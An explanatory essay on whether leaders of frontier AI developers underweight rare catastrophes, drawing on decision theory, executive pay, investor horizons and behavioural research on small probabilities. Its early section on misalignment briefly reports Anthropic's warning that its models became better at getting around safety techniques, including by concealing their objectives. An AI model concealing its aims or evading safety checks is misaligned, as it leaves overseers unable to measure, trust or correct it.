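# Do AI company leaders give too little weight to rare catastrophes? Time horizons, pay and the judgment of small probabilities

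## The decision and how to measure underweighting

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. Their leaders have to decide when to release a new model, how much to spend on making it safe, and whether to pause work on it. Waiting costs money and may lose customers to a rival, but releasing early may raise the chance of a very bad accident. Whether leaders give that accident enough weight depends on how they make these decisions and on what counts as "enough", which isn't obvious.

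### Tail risk and misalignment

A tail risk is a harm that is unlikely in any given year but very large if it happens. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. A very unlikely harm can therefore still be a large risk if it is severe enough. For example, a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $10 trillion costs as much, on average, as a certain loss of $10 billion.

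The tail risk here comes from misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. Developers may train a system on an imperfect stand-in for what they want, such as users' approval instead of correct answers, and the system learns to pursue the stand-in. Or the system may learn an aim that fits all of its training data but is wrong in new situations. The result may be only a chatbot that flatters people. The catastrophic version is loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

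Anthropic described this danger to investors in October 2026 in its S-1, the form a company files with the US securities regulator before first selling stock to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported the company's warning that misaligned systems could take harmful actions at scale with no human involved. Anthropic added that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that this might make it less able to measure their alignment. If so, leaders could know less about the probability of an accident as the damage it could do increases.

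### Who decides

Executives usually decide first. Under guidelines that OpenAI published in December 2023, its leadership decides whether to release a model, and its board can overrule them, even to hold back a model they consider safe, according to Firstpost's *Who's the boss?*. OpenAI later added a board committee on safety and security. Senior managers brief this committee on their evaluations before major releases, and the committee and the full board can delay a release, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined in 2025 to say whether it had ever used that power, according to the news agency UNB. So outsiders don't know whether this oversight has changed any decisions, and the directors depend at least partly on the executives for their information.

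At Anthropic, the founders hold more of the formal power. Seven co-founders, including chief executive Dario Amodei, control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while an independent trust elects a majority of the board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly and would have to act through the directors it elects, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*.

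Investors rarely pick a release date, but they can make it very hard for a board to stick to its decision. When OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees with valuable equity pressed for his return. He was back in five days, and two of the directors who had removed him resigned, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. The dispute was about who ran the company, not a particular model, but a director considering blocking a release would probably remember it.

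Safety budgets get less publicity. In most companies, executives draw up a budget and directors approve it, and safety work competes with products for the same staff and computing power.

Companies have made part of the decision about pauses and delays in advance. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a "frontier AI safety framework" in 2025, a document that commits a developer to specific protections if a model reaches a specific level of danger. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI applied its own framework and rated the Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. It then planned to release Astra but limit the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Such a framework narrows the choice,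 but somebody still has to judge whether the model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes such judgment calls and cannot guarantee getting them right.

### A worked example

A hypothetical company worth $1,000 billion has a new model ready. It can release the model now or spend six months on safety work first. Releasing now adds $30 billion to the company's value. It also adds a 1% chance, spread evenly over the next ten years, of an accident that destroys the company and does $10,000 billion of harm to everyone else.

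The expected loss is the probability of the accident multiplied by the size of the loss. For the company, that is 1% of $1,000 billion, or $10 billion. Society loses the company as well as the $10,000 billion, so its expected loss is 1% of $11,000 billion, or $110 billion.

| | Company's interest | Society's interest |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from releasing now | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| Loss if the accident happens | $1,000 billion | $11,000 billion |
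| Expected loss at a 1% chance | $10 billion | $110 billion |
| Gain minus expected loss | +$20 billion | −$80 billion |
| Break-even probability | 3% | about 0.27% |

The break-even probability is the added risk of an accident at which releasing now and waiting are equally good. It equals the gain from releasing now divided by the loss from an accident, which is 30 / 1,000, or 3%, for the company and 30 / 11,000, or about 0.27%, for society. Releasing now is better for both if the added risk is below 0.27%, and waiting is better for both if it is above 3%. In between, the company gains by releasing and society loses, even if everyone agrees on the facts.

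The company's break-even point also stays the same however much the accident harms other people, because the company cannot lose more than its whole value. If the harm to others were $100 trillion, society's break-even point would fall to about 0.03%, while the company's would still be 3%.

These figures are illustrative, though the company's size is realistic. Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion at the close of its first day of trading in November 2026, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The other numbers were chosen to make the arithmetic easy, and nobody has measured the real values.

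It isn't clear that anyone can estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe well. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) compares frontier AI with medicine. Doctors and regulators who worry that a new drug damages the liver already know what liver damage looks like and how much harm it does, so they only need to find out how often the drug causes it. With frontier AI, analysts cannot even list the events that might happen, and past experience is a poor guide to events that have never occurred. The paper proposes that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each. A US government terrorism insurance program did something similar when it had insurers estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. This approach could replace guesses with reasoned estimates, at least for disasters that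 someone has thought of.

Public statements about AI doom don't supply the missing number either. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, but that estimate covers the technology as a whole. The 1% in the example is the extra risk from releasing one model six months sooner, and the actual figure could be far smaller even if Amodei is right.

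The calculation also counts a loss in year ten the same as a loss tomorrow. It treats the whole $30 billion as a gain to society, although some of it might come at rivals' expense, and it leaves out what users would gain from having the model earlier. It also assumes that six months of safety work would remove all of the extra risk. If the work removed only half, waiting would still spare society $55 billion in expected losses at a cost of $30 billion. A society that especially dreads catastrophes, or doubts whether money can measure mass death, would want a break-even point below 0.27%.

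### Two benchmarks

A leader underweights a catastrophe by choosing as if it were less likely or less costly than the evidence at the time supports. Whether a choice does this depends on whose interest is the benchmark. At a 1% risk, the company comes out $20 billion ahead in expectation, so a leader who releases has not underweighted the accident by the company's interest but has badly underweighted it by society's. Releasing at a 5% risk underweights the accident by both benchmarks, because the company's own expected loss is then $50 billion. A leader can also give the accident too much weight, for example by insisting on waiting at a 0.1% risk, when society's expected loss is only $11 billion.

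People who argue about AI companies often seem to switch between these benchmarks. "They are being reckless with their own company" and "they are being reckless with everyone else" are different accusations that need different evidence. Bengio and colleagues support a version of the second when they write that developers "only internalise some of the potential cost" of the risks. Anthropic's S-1 also points this way. The company warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Victims or governments would bear any losses that neither the company nor its insurers could pay.

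The law doesn't clearly set one benchmark for these two companies. Both are public benefit corporations, whose directors balance shareholders' financial interests against a wider public good. Experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* said that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures whether it benefits society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when the public benefit "becomes costly". This happens in the worked example, where waiting costs $30 billion. A board could probably defend either waiting or releasing.

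Outside observers also can't tell from the decision alone why a leader released a model. Suppose she releases it at a true risk of 1%. She may have counted the company's loss correctly and ignored everyone else's. She may have counted everyone's loss but believed the risk was 0.2%, which reduces the expected loss to $22 billion. She may have accepted the 1% but looked only two years ahead, which gives the same figure. Or she may have given some weight to the harm to others, since releasing still looks worthwhile if she counts less than a fifth of it.

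The four main views of how AI leaders treat catastrophic risk differ over which part of the sum goes wrong:

- On the short-horizon view, it is the ten years, because leaders leave out accidents that would come after their pay, funding or tenure has run its course.
- On the misjudged-probability view, it is the 1%, which in leaders' decisions may carry a weight quite different from its true size.
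- On the view that others bear the loss, leaders have the 1% right and the $10,000 billion is missing.
- On the view that leaders have enough at stake to be careful, the missing term is what they would personally lose in a catastrophe, which pushes them toward waiting.

### Why outcomes are poor evidence

We can't tell whether the leaders were careful or careless just by looking at whether a disaster happened.

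Suppose a release adds a 0.1% risk of catastrophe and is the right decision by both benchmarks. About one in a thousand releases like it would still end in catastrophe. Investigators would then find warnings in the company's files, because a company that takes safety seriously records many warnings, most of which come to nothing. People who know an outcome tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias.

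If thirty companies each made the bad decision to release at a 1% risk, and the risks were independent, there would be about a 74% chance that none of them had an accident. All thirty leaders would then have clean records, even though each decision left society $80 billion worse off in expectation.

Ten years without an accident is weak evidence even of how large the risk was. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a release carried a 1% or a 0.1% risk of an accident over those ten years. If none occurred, her confidence in the lower figure should rise from 50% to only about 50.2%. If one did, she should be about 91% confident in the higher figure. But she would still have learned only about the size of the risk. A leader may have had good reasons at the time to believe it was 0.1%, even if that belief was wrong.

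To judge the decision itself, an investigator needs evidence from before the outcome showing which warnings reached the people in charge, how likely they thought an accident was, and what they expected to lose by delaying. Decisions that ended well need the same scrutiny, but a company that took an unwise risk and avoided an accident has little reason to release its records.

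## The view that pay, funding and tenure shorten leaders' horizons

In the worked example, the chance of an accident over ten years is 1%. A leader who will have sold her shares within two years faces only a fifth of that risk, or 0.2%. She can estimate the risk correctly and still give it only a fifth of its full weight.

An executive's time horizon is the period over which a decision's results still affect her pay, wealth or position. On the short-horizon view, ordinary features of corporate life make this period much shorter than the time an AI accident might take to happen.

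### Leaving before the accident

The simplest reason is that people change jobs. In *Rational Accidents*, a book about jetliners and other technologies whose failures are catastrophic, Downer (2024) argues that managers hold a post for only a few years and have to satisfy investors who read quarterly earnings reports. He argues that this makes it "difficult to create accountability structures that prioritize the prevention of very rare accidents", however bad the accidents.

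If the risk of an accident is 0.1% per year, a chief executive who stays for five years has a 99.5% chance of leaving before one happens. But if she delays a model by six months, all the harm to the business comes during her own tenure. The board can't easily reward her for the delay either, since a careless executive would probably have the same clean record and have released more products.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) quotes Downer's argument but cautions that managers may resist safety spending without spending too little. Sociologists have often found managers resisting such spending when it conflicts with profits, but some precautions cost more than they are worth. Short tenure gives managers a reason to resist the worthwhile ones too. Trout suggests that insurers could help by raising a company's premiums now for an accident that may come later. He works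 for a company that insures AI risks, so he has an interest in the idea.

Downer's argument fits hired managers better than founders. Founders who hold as many votes as Anthropic's do can probably expect to stay longer than a typical chief executive, though founders can also lose their jobs, as Altman briefly did.

A leader can also stay in her job and sell her shares. Companies usually grant shares on a vesting schedule, which sets when they become the holder's own, and four years is a common length. Suppose a leader owns 1% of the hypothetical $1,000 billion company, so that her stake is worth $10 billion. Releasing the model now adds 3% to the company's value and $300 million to hers. Her expected loss from the accident depends on when she sells:

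- If she keeps everything for ten years, it is $100 million.
- If she sells a quarter of her stake at the end of each of the next four years, it is $25 million.
- If she sells everything after two years, it is $20 million.

At a 1% risk, none of this changes her decision, because the company itself gains by releasing. Her horizon matters when the risk is higher. The company's break-even probability is 3%, but a leader who sells after two years bears only a fifth of the risk, so her break-even is 15%. At a 5% risk, the company loses $20 billion in expectation by releasing while she still gains $200 million, so she would be reckless with her shareholders' money as well as with everyone else's safety.

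Vesting schedules can make executives' horizons look shorter than they are. Many companies grant them new shares every year, so an executive who sells her old shares still has others she can't sell yet. An accident that destroyed the company would also cost her the salary and grants she expected in later years.

### Pay that stops falling

Option-like pay protects leaders from some losses even while they hold it, because its value grows with gains but stops falling once losses reach a certain point. A stock option, for example, gives its holder the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. If the shares end up below that price, she doesn't use the option, and she gets nothing from it however far below they are.

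The table compares a leader who owns 1% of the hypothetical company with one who has options to buy 1% of it at today's value. It assumes that both cash in only after the ten years end, so neither can sell before a catastrophe in that period.

| | Shares in 1% of the company | Options on 1% of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | $10 billion | $0 |
| Company releases, no accident | $10.3 billion | $0.3 billion |
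| Company releases, accident | $0 | $0 |
| Average result of releasing at a 1% risk | $10.2 billion | $0.30 billion |
| Average result of releasing at a 5% risk | $9.8 billion | $0.29 billion |
| Average result of releasing at a 50% risk | $5.2 billion | $0.15 billion |

The leader with shares does better by releasing if the risk of an accident is 1%, but by waiting if it is 5%. The leader with options does better by releasing even if the risk is 50%, because she gets nothing if she waits, so an accident can't leave her worse off.

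This result depends on the options being new. If the leader had received her options when the company was worth $100 billion, they would now be worth $9 billion, and she would lose all of it in an accident. Old options in a company that has grown a lot work almost like shares, so option-like pay is probably a weaker explanation for early leaders of frontier developers than for executives who joined recently at a high valuation.

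Better contracts may not solve the problem. *Risking Other People's Money*, a theoretical paper, looks at managers who can't lose more than their stake. In its model, shareholders have to cut a manager's rewards after poor results, or she might stop making an effort. A manager with little left to lose will then take on disaster risk, even under the best contract shareholders can write. If shareholders can tell afterward that a disaster struck, they can discourage this by promising her a large bonus for bringing the company through it. But if her results are bad enough, she forfeits the bonus and again has a reason to gamble. Leaders of AI companies that are falling behind may therefore be more likely to risk disaster than leaders of companies that are ahead.

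Later evidence on banks and other companies tests whether pay has these effects in practice.

### Investors with deadlines

Venture capital funds raise money from pension funds and other investors, buy stakes in young companies, and typically have about ten years to return the proceeds. A fund that bought into a frontier developer eight years ago has two years left, so it faces the same 0.2% chance of the accident as the leader who sells. Its managers also want a good result to show when they raise their next fund. A fund in its first year would face the whole 1%, so the effect depends on how old the funds are when the company has to decide. By the time a developer is worth hundreds of billions of dollars, its earliest backers are probably close to their deadlines.

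A company that needs money soon has a short horizon even if its shareholders are patient. Suppose the hypothetical company has to raise $100 billion during the six months of safety work. If new investors valued it at $1,000 billion before the investment, they would get about 9% of the company. If the delay made them expect slower growth and they valued it at $800 billion, they would get about 11%. The existing owners would permanently give up an extra 2% of the company, even if the model later sold just as well.

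What investors reward can also change what a company works on. Aghion and Stein (2008) study companies whose managers must divide limited time between growth and profit margins, while the stock market's emphasis can shift from one to the other. Safety work involves a similar trade-off because it uses researchers and computing power that could produce growth, and investors see growth much sooner than safety benefits.

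### When selling early escapes the risk

All of this depends on what buyers know. If investors understood that releasing the model added a 1% chance of destroying the company, they would immediately take $10 billion off its value, and the leader with a 1% stake would lose $100 million whether she sold the next day or in ten years. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* similarly argues that in a perfect market, even shareholders who sell very quickly benefit from a company's good long-term investments, because the share price rises before the investments pay off.

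Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, shows how this protection can fail even when investors are rational. In his model, a company's normal earnings have a lasting part and a random part, and nobody can observe either one directly. Investors forecast future earnings from this year's. A manager can raise this year's earnings by "borrowing" from next year's, for instance by skipping a worthwhile investment, and outsiders can't see how much she borrows. She plans to sell some of her shares at this year's price.

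She keeps borrowing until the cost of the last dollar equals what she gains from it:

c′(b) = [(1 + r) / (1 − π)] × [1 + πα₀ / r]

Here b is the amount she borrows, c′(b) is what the last borrowed dollar costs the company next year, r is the discount rate, and π is the fraction of her shares she sells now. The last term, α₀, is how much investors raise their forecast of yearly earnings for each extra dollar the company reports.

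Suppose r is 10%, she sells a fifth of her shares, and α₀ is 0.25. An extra dollar of earnings makes investors expect another 25 cents every year, which is worth $2.50 today. Selling a fifth of her shares at the higher price therefore brings her 50 cents on top of the dollar itself. Because she keeps only four-fifths of her shares, she bears only four-fifths of next year's cost. According to the formula, she will give up to about $2.06 next year to report one more dollar now. If she weren't selling any shares, she would stop at $1.10, which is the efficient level.

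In Stein's model, investors know that managers inflate earnings, so they work out by how much and subtract it. Managers keep inflating earnings because a manager who stopped would report lower earnings and investors would still subtract the usual amount. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would be better off if managers reported honestly and investors believed them, but then each manager would gain by cheating.

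A share price can therefore include an allowance for hidden risk and still give leaders no reason to reduce that risk. Suppose investors assume that every AI company skimps on safety and take $10 billion off the hypothetical company's value. A leader who waits gets the same discount as one who releases, because investors can't tell which of them did the safety work, and she also gives up the $30 billion gain. The price gives her a reason to reduce the risk only if it depends on what her own company does.

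Investors can see a six-month delay, but they can't easily see how much danger it removed. They also can't see whether a team that released on time rushed its testing. Investors can learn from general warnings, such as those in Anthropic's S-1, that a catastrophe is possible, but not how much risk a particular release adds. Stein's argument therefore applies best to the quality of safety work, which outsiders can hardly observe.

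Stein adds that a company's need for new funding has the same effect as a manager's plan to sell shares, since both make today's share price matter more. A company with plenty of cash can ignore the price for longer. But he expects less of this pressure at start-ups, whose current earnings reveal little about their future. Biotechnology companies can lose money for years while investors wait for a drug. This makes the model hard to apply to frontier developers, whose value depends heavily on products they haven't built yet. The pressure might still arise from other measures, such as sales growth or scores on capability tests, if investors use them to predict a developer's future and leaders can improve them by neglecting safety.

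Catastrophes also differ from the sacrifices in the model, which cost the company money the following year. Investors who see these losses repeatedly can learn how much to subtract. A company that takes a 1% risk of catastrophe usually loses nothing, so investors have little to learn from. They could subtract too little, and a leader who sold her shares early would then get too high a price for them and pass the risk on to the buyers.

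### What executives say they would sacrifice

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, asked financial executives whether they would give up long-term value to improve their reported results. They emailed a survey to 3,174 members of a professional organization and handed out paper copies at a conference in New York in November 2003. They received answers from 401 companies, mostly from chief financial officers, a response rate of about 10%. They also interviewed 20 executives.

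About 80% of respondents said that if their company were about to miss its quarterly earnings target, it might cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% said it might delay a new project even at a small sacrifice in value. Another question concerned a project with a 16% return at a company with a 12% cost of capital. On average, respondents put the chance of accepting it at 80% if the company would still meet analysts' forecasts, and at 59% if accepting it meant missing them by ten cents a share.

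The survey's best-known figure comes from a slightly different question, which asked how much value respondents' companies would give up to avoid bumpy earnings. Of all respondents, 78% said at least some, but most of those chose a small amount. Only 24% chose a moderate sacrifice and 2% a large one. Among the much smaller group at technology companies, about 92% said their company would give up some value.

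Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal later argued in *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (2006) that these legal sacrifices added up to more than investors lost in the big accounting frauds of the time.

Bonuses don't seem to have been the main reason executives wanted to hit targets. Only 16% agreed that smoother earnings were attractive because they increased bonuses, while more than three-quarters said managers' concern for their reputation helped explain the desire to hit targets. "I miss the target, I'm out of a job," one executive said. Graham and colleagues note that people may be reluctant to admit they care about bonuses. But if the executives answered honestly, fear of losing a job shortens horizons more than pay does, and changing pay alone would leave much of the problem in place.

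The survey is good evidence that executives knowingly trade long-term value for short-term results, but weaker evidence about how they treat catastrophes. The response rate was low, the situations were hypothetical, and no question covered a small chance of destroying the company. Many of the executives also thought they were choosing the lesser evil, since a missed target could send the share price down sharply. An executive who delays a slightly profitable project may still refuse to risk a disaster.

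### Whether the damage would show

If short horizons were common and harmful, American companies should have become less profitable by now. Kaplan (2018), in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short‐Term Oriented?*, finds no such decline, even though critics have accused these companies of shortsightedness for at least 40 years. An article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, makes a similar argument based on 30 years of rising profits. The Harvard law professor Mark Roe has also argued that economy-wide damage from short horizons is hard to find.

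Stein gives one reason for caution, which is that managers are most likely to make sacrifices that don't appear in the accounts. But enough of these sacrifices should eventually reduce profits, even if nobody can trace the individual decisions. Kaplan's reply is strong against the claim that short-termism is steadily ruining American business.

It is much weaker against the claim that leaders neglect rare disasters. Suppose a company saves $1 billion a year by skipping safety work and takes on a 0.2% yearly chance of losing $1,000 billion. It accepts $2 billion a year in expected losses to save $1 billion. Yet it has about a 92% chance of going 40 years without the accident, and if it does, someone studying its profits would see only an extra $40 billion and think the company was well run.

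This excuse applies only to some risks. If 500 companies each took that gamble, about one a year would have a disaster, and the losses would be obvious in national figures. Kaplan's evidence therefore counts against widespread neglect of risks that many companies share, at least when the companies pay for the damage themselves. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers and a few years of history, so a rare disaster may not have happened yet even if leaders are neglecting the risk. Profits also wouldn't show harm that fell mostly on other people.

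Kaplan's reply weakens the short-horizon view but doesn't refute it. People who worry about AI companies can't assume that short-termism in American business is proven and that AI must be the latest case.

### Paying safety evaluators in cash

As a partial remedy, the AI safety writer Adam Scholl argues that AI companies should pay cash, not shares, to the people who judge whether a new model is safe to build and release. The companies now pay nearly all of their staff partly in shares, including these people, and the shares would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models. Anyone whose job is to raise the alarm could therefore lose a great deal of money by doing it.

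In the worked example, an evaluator with $5 million in shares would give up $150,000 if her warning led to a six-month delay. If the warning made the company abandon the model and the share price halved, she would lose $2.5 million. She might not lie about her test results for that money, but she has to make many uncertain judgments, and the money could influence them without her noticing.

One objection to paying evaluators in cash is that shares make a warning more convincing. If an evaluator will lose millions by speaking up, her colleagues have good reason to think she means it. They may also trust her more if the company pays her like everyone else, instead of treating her as an outside inspector. Supporters of cash pay answer that a company should act on the size of the risk, not on how much money the evaluator lost by reporting it. That is surely right for a company with good procedures,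 but a company without them might ignore a warning from someone who lost nothing by giving it. At least one person who raised this objection still favors cash pay.

Another objection is that Scholl's proposal would be expensive. Replacing every researcher's shares with cash could cost a large developer hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but the proposal would cost far less because it covers only the few staff who evaluate risk. The company would have to decide exactly who counts as an evaluator, but it should know that anyway.

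Some people have suggested that a company could give staff shares that pay out only if AI turns out to be safe and widely beneficial, or offer no salary and a huge prize to anyone whose warning proves correct. The lack of a salary would exclude capable people who need an income, and it might be hard to prove that a warning was right if the company acted on it and nothing happened.

Paying an evaluator in cash also wouldn't remove her fear of losing her job, a concern that seems to have mattered more than bonuses to the executives in the 2003 survey. She usually only advises. The executives who receive her report still own shares, and they may overrule an honest warning if their horizons are short.

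If those executives were also paid in cash rather than shares, they would no longer gain from a rushed release, but they would also have much less to lose if an accident destroyed the company. On the short-horizon view, the remedy for them is instead to make them keep their shares for much longer. A leader who had to hold her shares for the full ten years would have the same break-even point as the company, which is still far higher than society's.

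## The view that leaders misjudge small probabilities

On the misjudged-probability view, leaders may sincerely want to avoid a catastrophe but give it a weight in their decisions that doesn't match its probability. If a leader treats a 1% chance of an accident as zero, making her keep her shares for ten years won't help, because she will still count her expected loss from an accident as zero, even with a $10 billion stake.

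### Two meanings of "probability neglect"

Critics of executives often call this mistake "probability neglect", usually meaning that executives treat a small probability as if it were zero. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term mainly for the opposite mistake. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he argues that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and think little about how likely it is. After a plane crash, for example, some people take the train even though they accept that flying is very safe. But he adds that people who neglect probability may also treat some real risks as if they didn't exist.

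People make both mistakes because they respond too little to differences in probability. In the worked example, a leader acting in society's interest should release the model at a 0.1% risk but wait at 1%. If she treats the two risks alike, she will either wrongly release at 1% or wrongly wait at 0.1%.

### The weighting function

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, give a standard formula for how people weigh probabilities. In their theory, people multiply the value of an outcome by a decision weight instead of its probability. For a single possible loss with probability p, the weight is:

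w(p) = p^δ / [p^δ + (1 − p)^δ]^(1/δ)

The number δ controls how far the weight departs from the probability, and the two are equal when δ is 1. Tversky and Kahneman estimated δ from the choices of 25 graduate students between gambles and sure amounts of money, and the median estimate for losses was 0.69.

For a 5% chance of a loss, 0.05^0.69 is about 0.127 and 0.95^0.69 is about 0.965. They add up to 1.092, which becomes 1.136 when raised to the power 1/0.69. The weight is therefore 0.127 / 1.136, or about 11%, so people act as if the loss were more than twice as likely as it is. People give too little weight to high probabilities, treating a 90% chance as about 77%.

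At a 1% risk, the formula gives a weight of about 4%. A leader who followed it would treat the company's expected loss as $40 billion instead of $10 billion, and she would wait. Her break-even probability would fall from 3% to about 0.7%, leaving aside other parts of the theory, such as people's extra dislike of losses. That is still above society's break-even probability of 0.27%, so even a leader who greatly overweights the accident's probability could release too early if she ignores the harm to others.

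But Tversky and Kahneman claim that the formula fits well only for probabilities between 5% and 95%, which excludes 1%. They warn that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them completely. Their results at 1% are uneven. The median student treated a 1% chance of losing $200 as equivalent to a sure loss of $3, which is 1.5 times the expected loss. For a 1% chance of losing $400, the figure was $14, or 3.5 times the expected loss.

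The added risk from releasing an AI model may well be 1% or less, where the formula can't say which way leaders will err.

### What pushes people in each direction

Strong emotion can make people overreact to small probabilities. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked participants to imagine facing either a $20 penalty or a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid it. Some were given a 1% chance of the bad outcome and others a 99% chance.

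| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Median payment to avoid a $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Median payment to avoid an electric shock | $7 | $10 |

If avoiding a nearly certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about 10 cents, but people offered 70 times as much.

Sunstein ran a similar experiment with 83 law students, who said what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the risk was ten times higher, the average amount was 2.7 times higher among students who read a plain description of the cancer and 1.8 times higher among those who read a gruesome one. The difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant, but neither group came close to offering ten times as much.

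Hope can have the same effect as fear. Most of Rottenstreich and Hsee's participants preferred cash to a kiss from their favorite film star when either was certain, but preferred the kiss when the chance of getting either was small. Sunstein also argues that people who strongly like a product tend not to think about its risks, even when the risks aren't small. An AI leader might find human extinction vivid and frightening, but she might find curing diseases just as vivid, so we can't tell from emotion alone whether she will be too cautious or too bold.

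People tend to underweight rare events when they learn about them from experience. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students a series of choices between gambles. Half read the odds. The others saw two buttons on a screen and could press each as often as they liked to see what it produced, before choosing one to play for real money.

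One problem offered a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32 points, which is slightly worse on average. Of the students who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who had pressed the buttons. Each group had only 25 students for each problem, but the results pointed the same way in all six problems, and the difference was statistically significant in five.

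One reason is that the students didn't press the buttons many times. The median was 15 presses across both buttons, and 78% of the students saw the rare outcome less often than its odds implied. If a gamble has a 10% chance of a loss, someone who tries it seven times has about a 48% chance of never seeing the loss.

Researchers disagree about whether small samples fully explain why people underweight rare events when they learn from experience. Barron and Ursino (2013) argue in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that they don't. If AI company leaders neglect catastrophes only because they have never seen one, a good written estimate of the risk should correct the mistake. But if learning from experience itself makes people underweight rare events, leaders may read the estimate and still discount it.

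Later experiments suggest that experience can outweigh a written warning. When people chose between a sure loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, most first took the sure loss. After seeing the results of fewer than five rounds, they came to prefer the gamble. A leader who has released many models without a catastrophe could similarly become less careful with each release, even if her staff's warnings stay the same.

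People also respond very differently to small risks. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had people in a laboratory bid for insurance against unlikely losses. The bids split into two groups, one at or near zero and the other far above the expected loss. Sunstein takes this as evidence of a threshold, below which people treat a risk as zero and above which they pay too much. Trout cites research suggesting that people who worry more have a lower threshold.

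An average can hide this split. If half the bidders offered nothing and half offered twice the expected loss, the average bid would equal the expected loss even though nobody bid that amount. A company has only one chief executive, so its decision may depend heavily on whether that person ignores small probabilities or gives them too much weight.

### What managers and founders do

Managers seem to think about risk differently from decision theorists. *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (March and Shapira, 1987) draws on interviews with executives in the United States and Israel. Most of the executives thought of risk as the size of a possible loss and paid much less attention to its probability. They also believed that a skilled manager could control risk. March and Shapira concluded that managers tend to ignore very unlikely outcomes, however serious they would be.

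Similarly, Sunstein describes a study in which people making imaginary business decisions rarely asked for information about probabilities.

Ignoring very unlikely events is sometimes sensible, because a company can't prepare for every possible disaster. But Sunstein notes that while an individual can reasonably ignore a 1-in-500,000 risk, a regulator shouldn't if 200 million people face it, since about 400 of them would be harmed. The leader of a company whose product might harm everyone is in a position closer to the regulator's.

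Rounding a small risk down to zero also leads to error when a company takes many such risks. Suppose a company makes 100 releases, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. A leader might treat each release as safe, but the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 9.5%.

Finance chiefs also tend to be too sure of their forecasts. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) used ten years of surveys in which chief financial officers predicted the US stock market's return over the following year. Each gave a range that should have contained the actual return 80% of the time. The return fell inside the range only 36% of the time. Companies whose finance chiefs gave narrower ranges also tended to invest and borrow more.

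This shows that executives can badly underestimate how far results may differ from their expectations. But the ranges left out 1-in-10 outcomes, both good and bad, which are much more common than catastrophes. The finance chiefs were also predicting something they couldn't control, whereas AI leaders can investigate their own models before releasing them.

Founders are often very optimistic about their own companies. In *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988) surveyed 2,994 people who had recently become business owners. 81% put their chance of success at 7 in 10 or better, and 33% said they were certain to succeed. The owners gave similar businesses noticeably lower odds. Poorly prepared owners were as optimistic as well-prepared ones.

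A founder's optimism about sales doesn't prove that she underestimates accidents. Several AI leaders publicly give high probabilities of an AI catastrophe, so they don't seem to deny the danger. They may still think their own company is less likely to cause one. Trout describes optimism as estimating the average risk correctly while believing that one's own risk is below average. A founder who thinks AI is very dangerous but trusts her own company to build it safely fits this description. She could be right, but the leaders of rival companies can believe the same about theirs.

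A stated probability may also differ from the weight a leader gives it when she decides. Researchers infer decision weights from people's choices, not their statements. A leader could tell an interviewer that the risk is 10% and then make decisions that make sense only if it is 0.1%.

### Why optimists may end up in charge

Markets can put optimists in charge even if people's estimates are right on average. Economists call this the winner's curse when it happens in auctions. Suppose several companies bid for an oil field without knowing how much oil it holds. The highest bidder is probably the one that overestimated the oil the most, so it tends to pay too much unless it allows for this. Trout thinks the winner's curse is likely in the AI industry, which is young and has many companies backed by venture capital.

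Suppose five companies like the one in the worked example could each release a similar model, and the true added risk is 4%. Their leaders estimate it at 2%, 3.5%, 4%, 4.5% and 6%. The average estimate is correct, and four of the leaders wait because their estimates are above the company's break-even point of 3%. The leader who estimated 2% releases her model, and if it causes a catastrophe, the other companies' caution won't have protected anyone.

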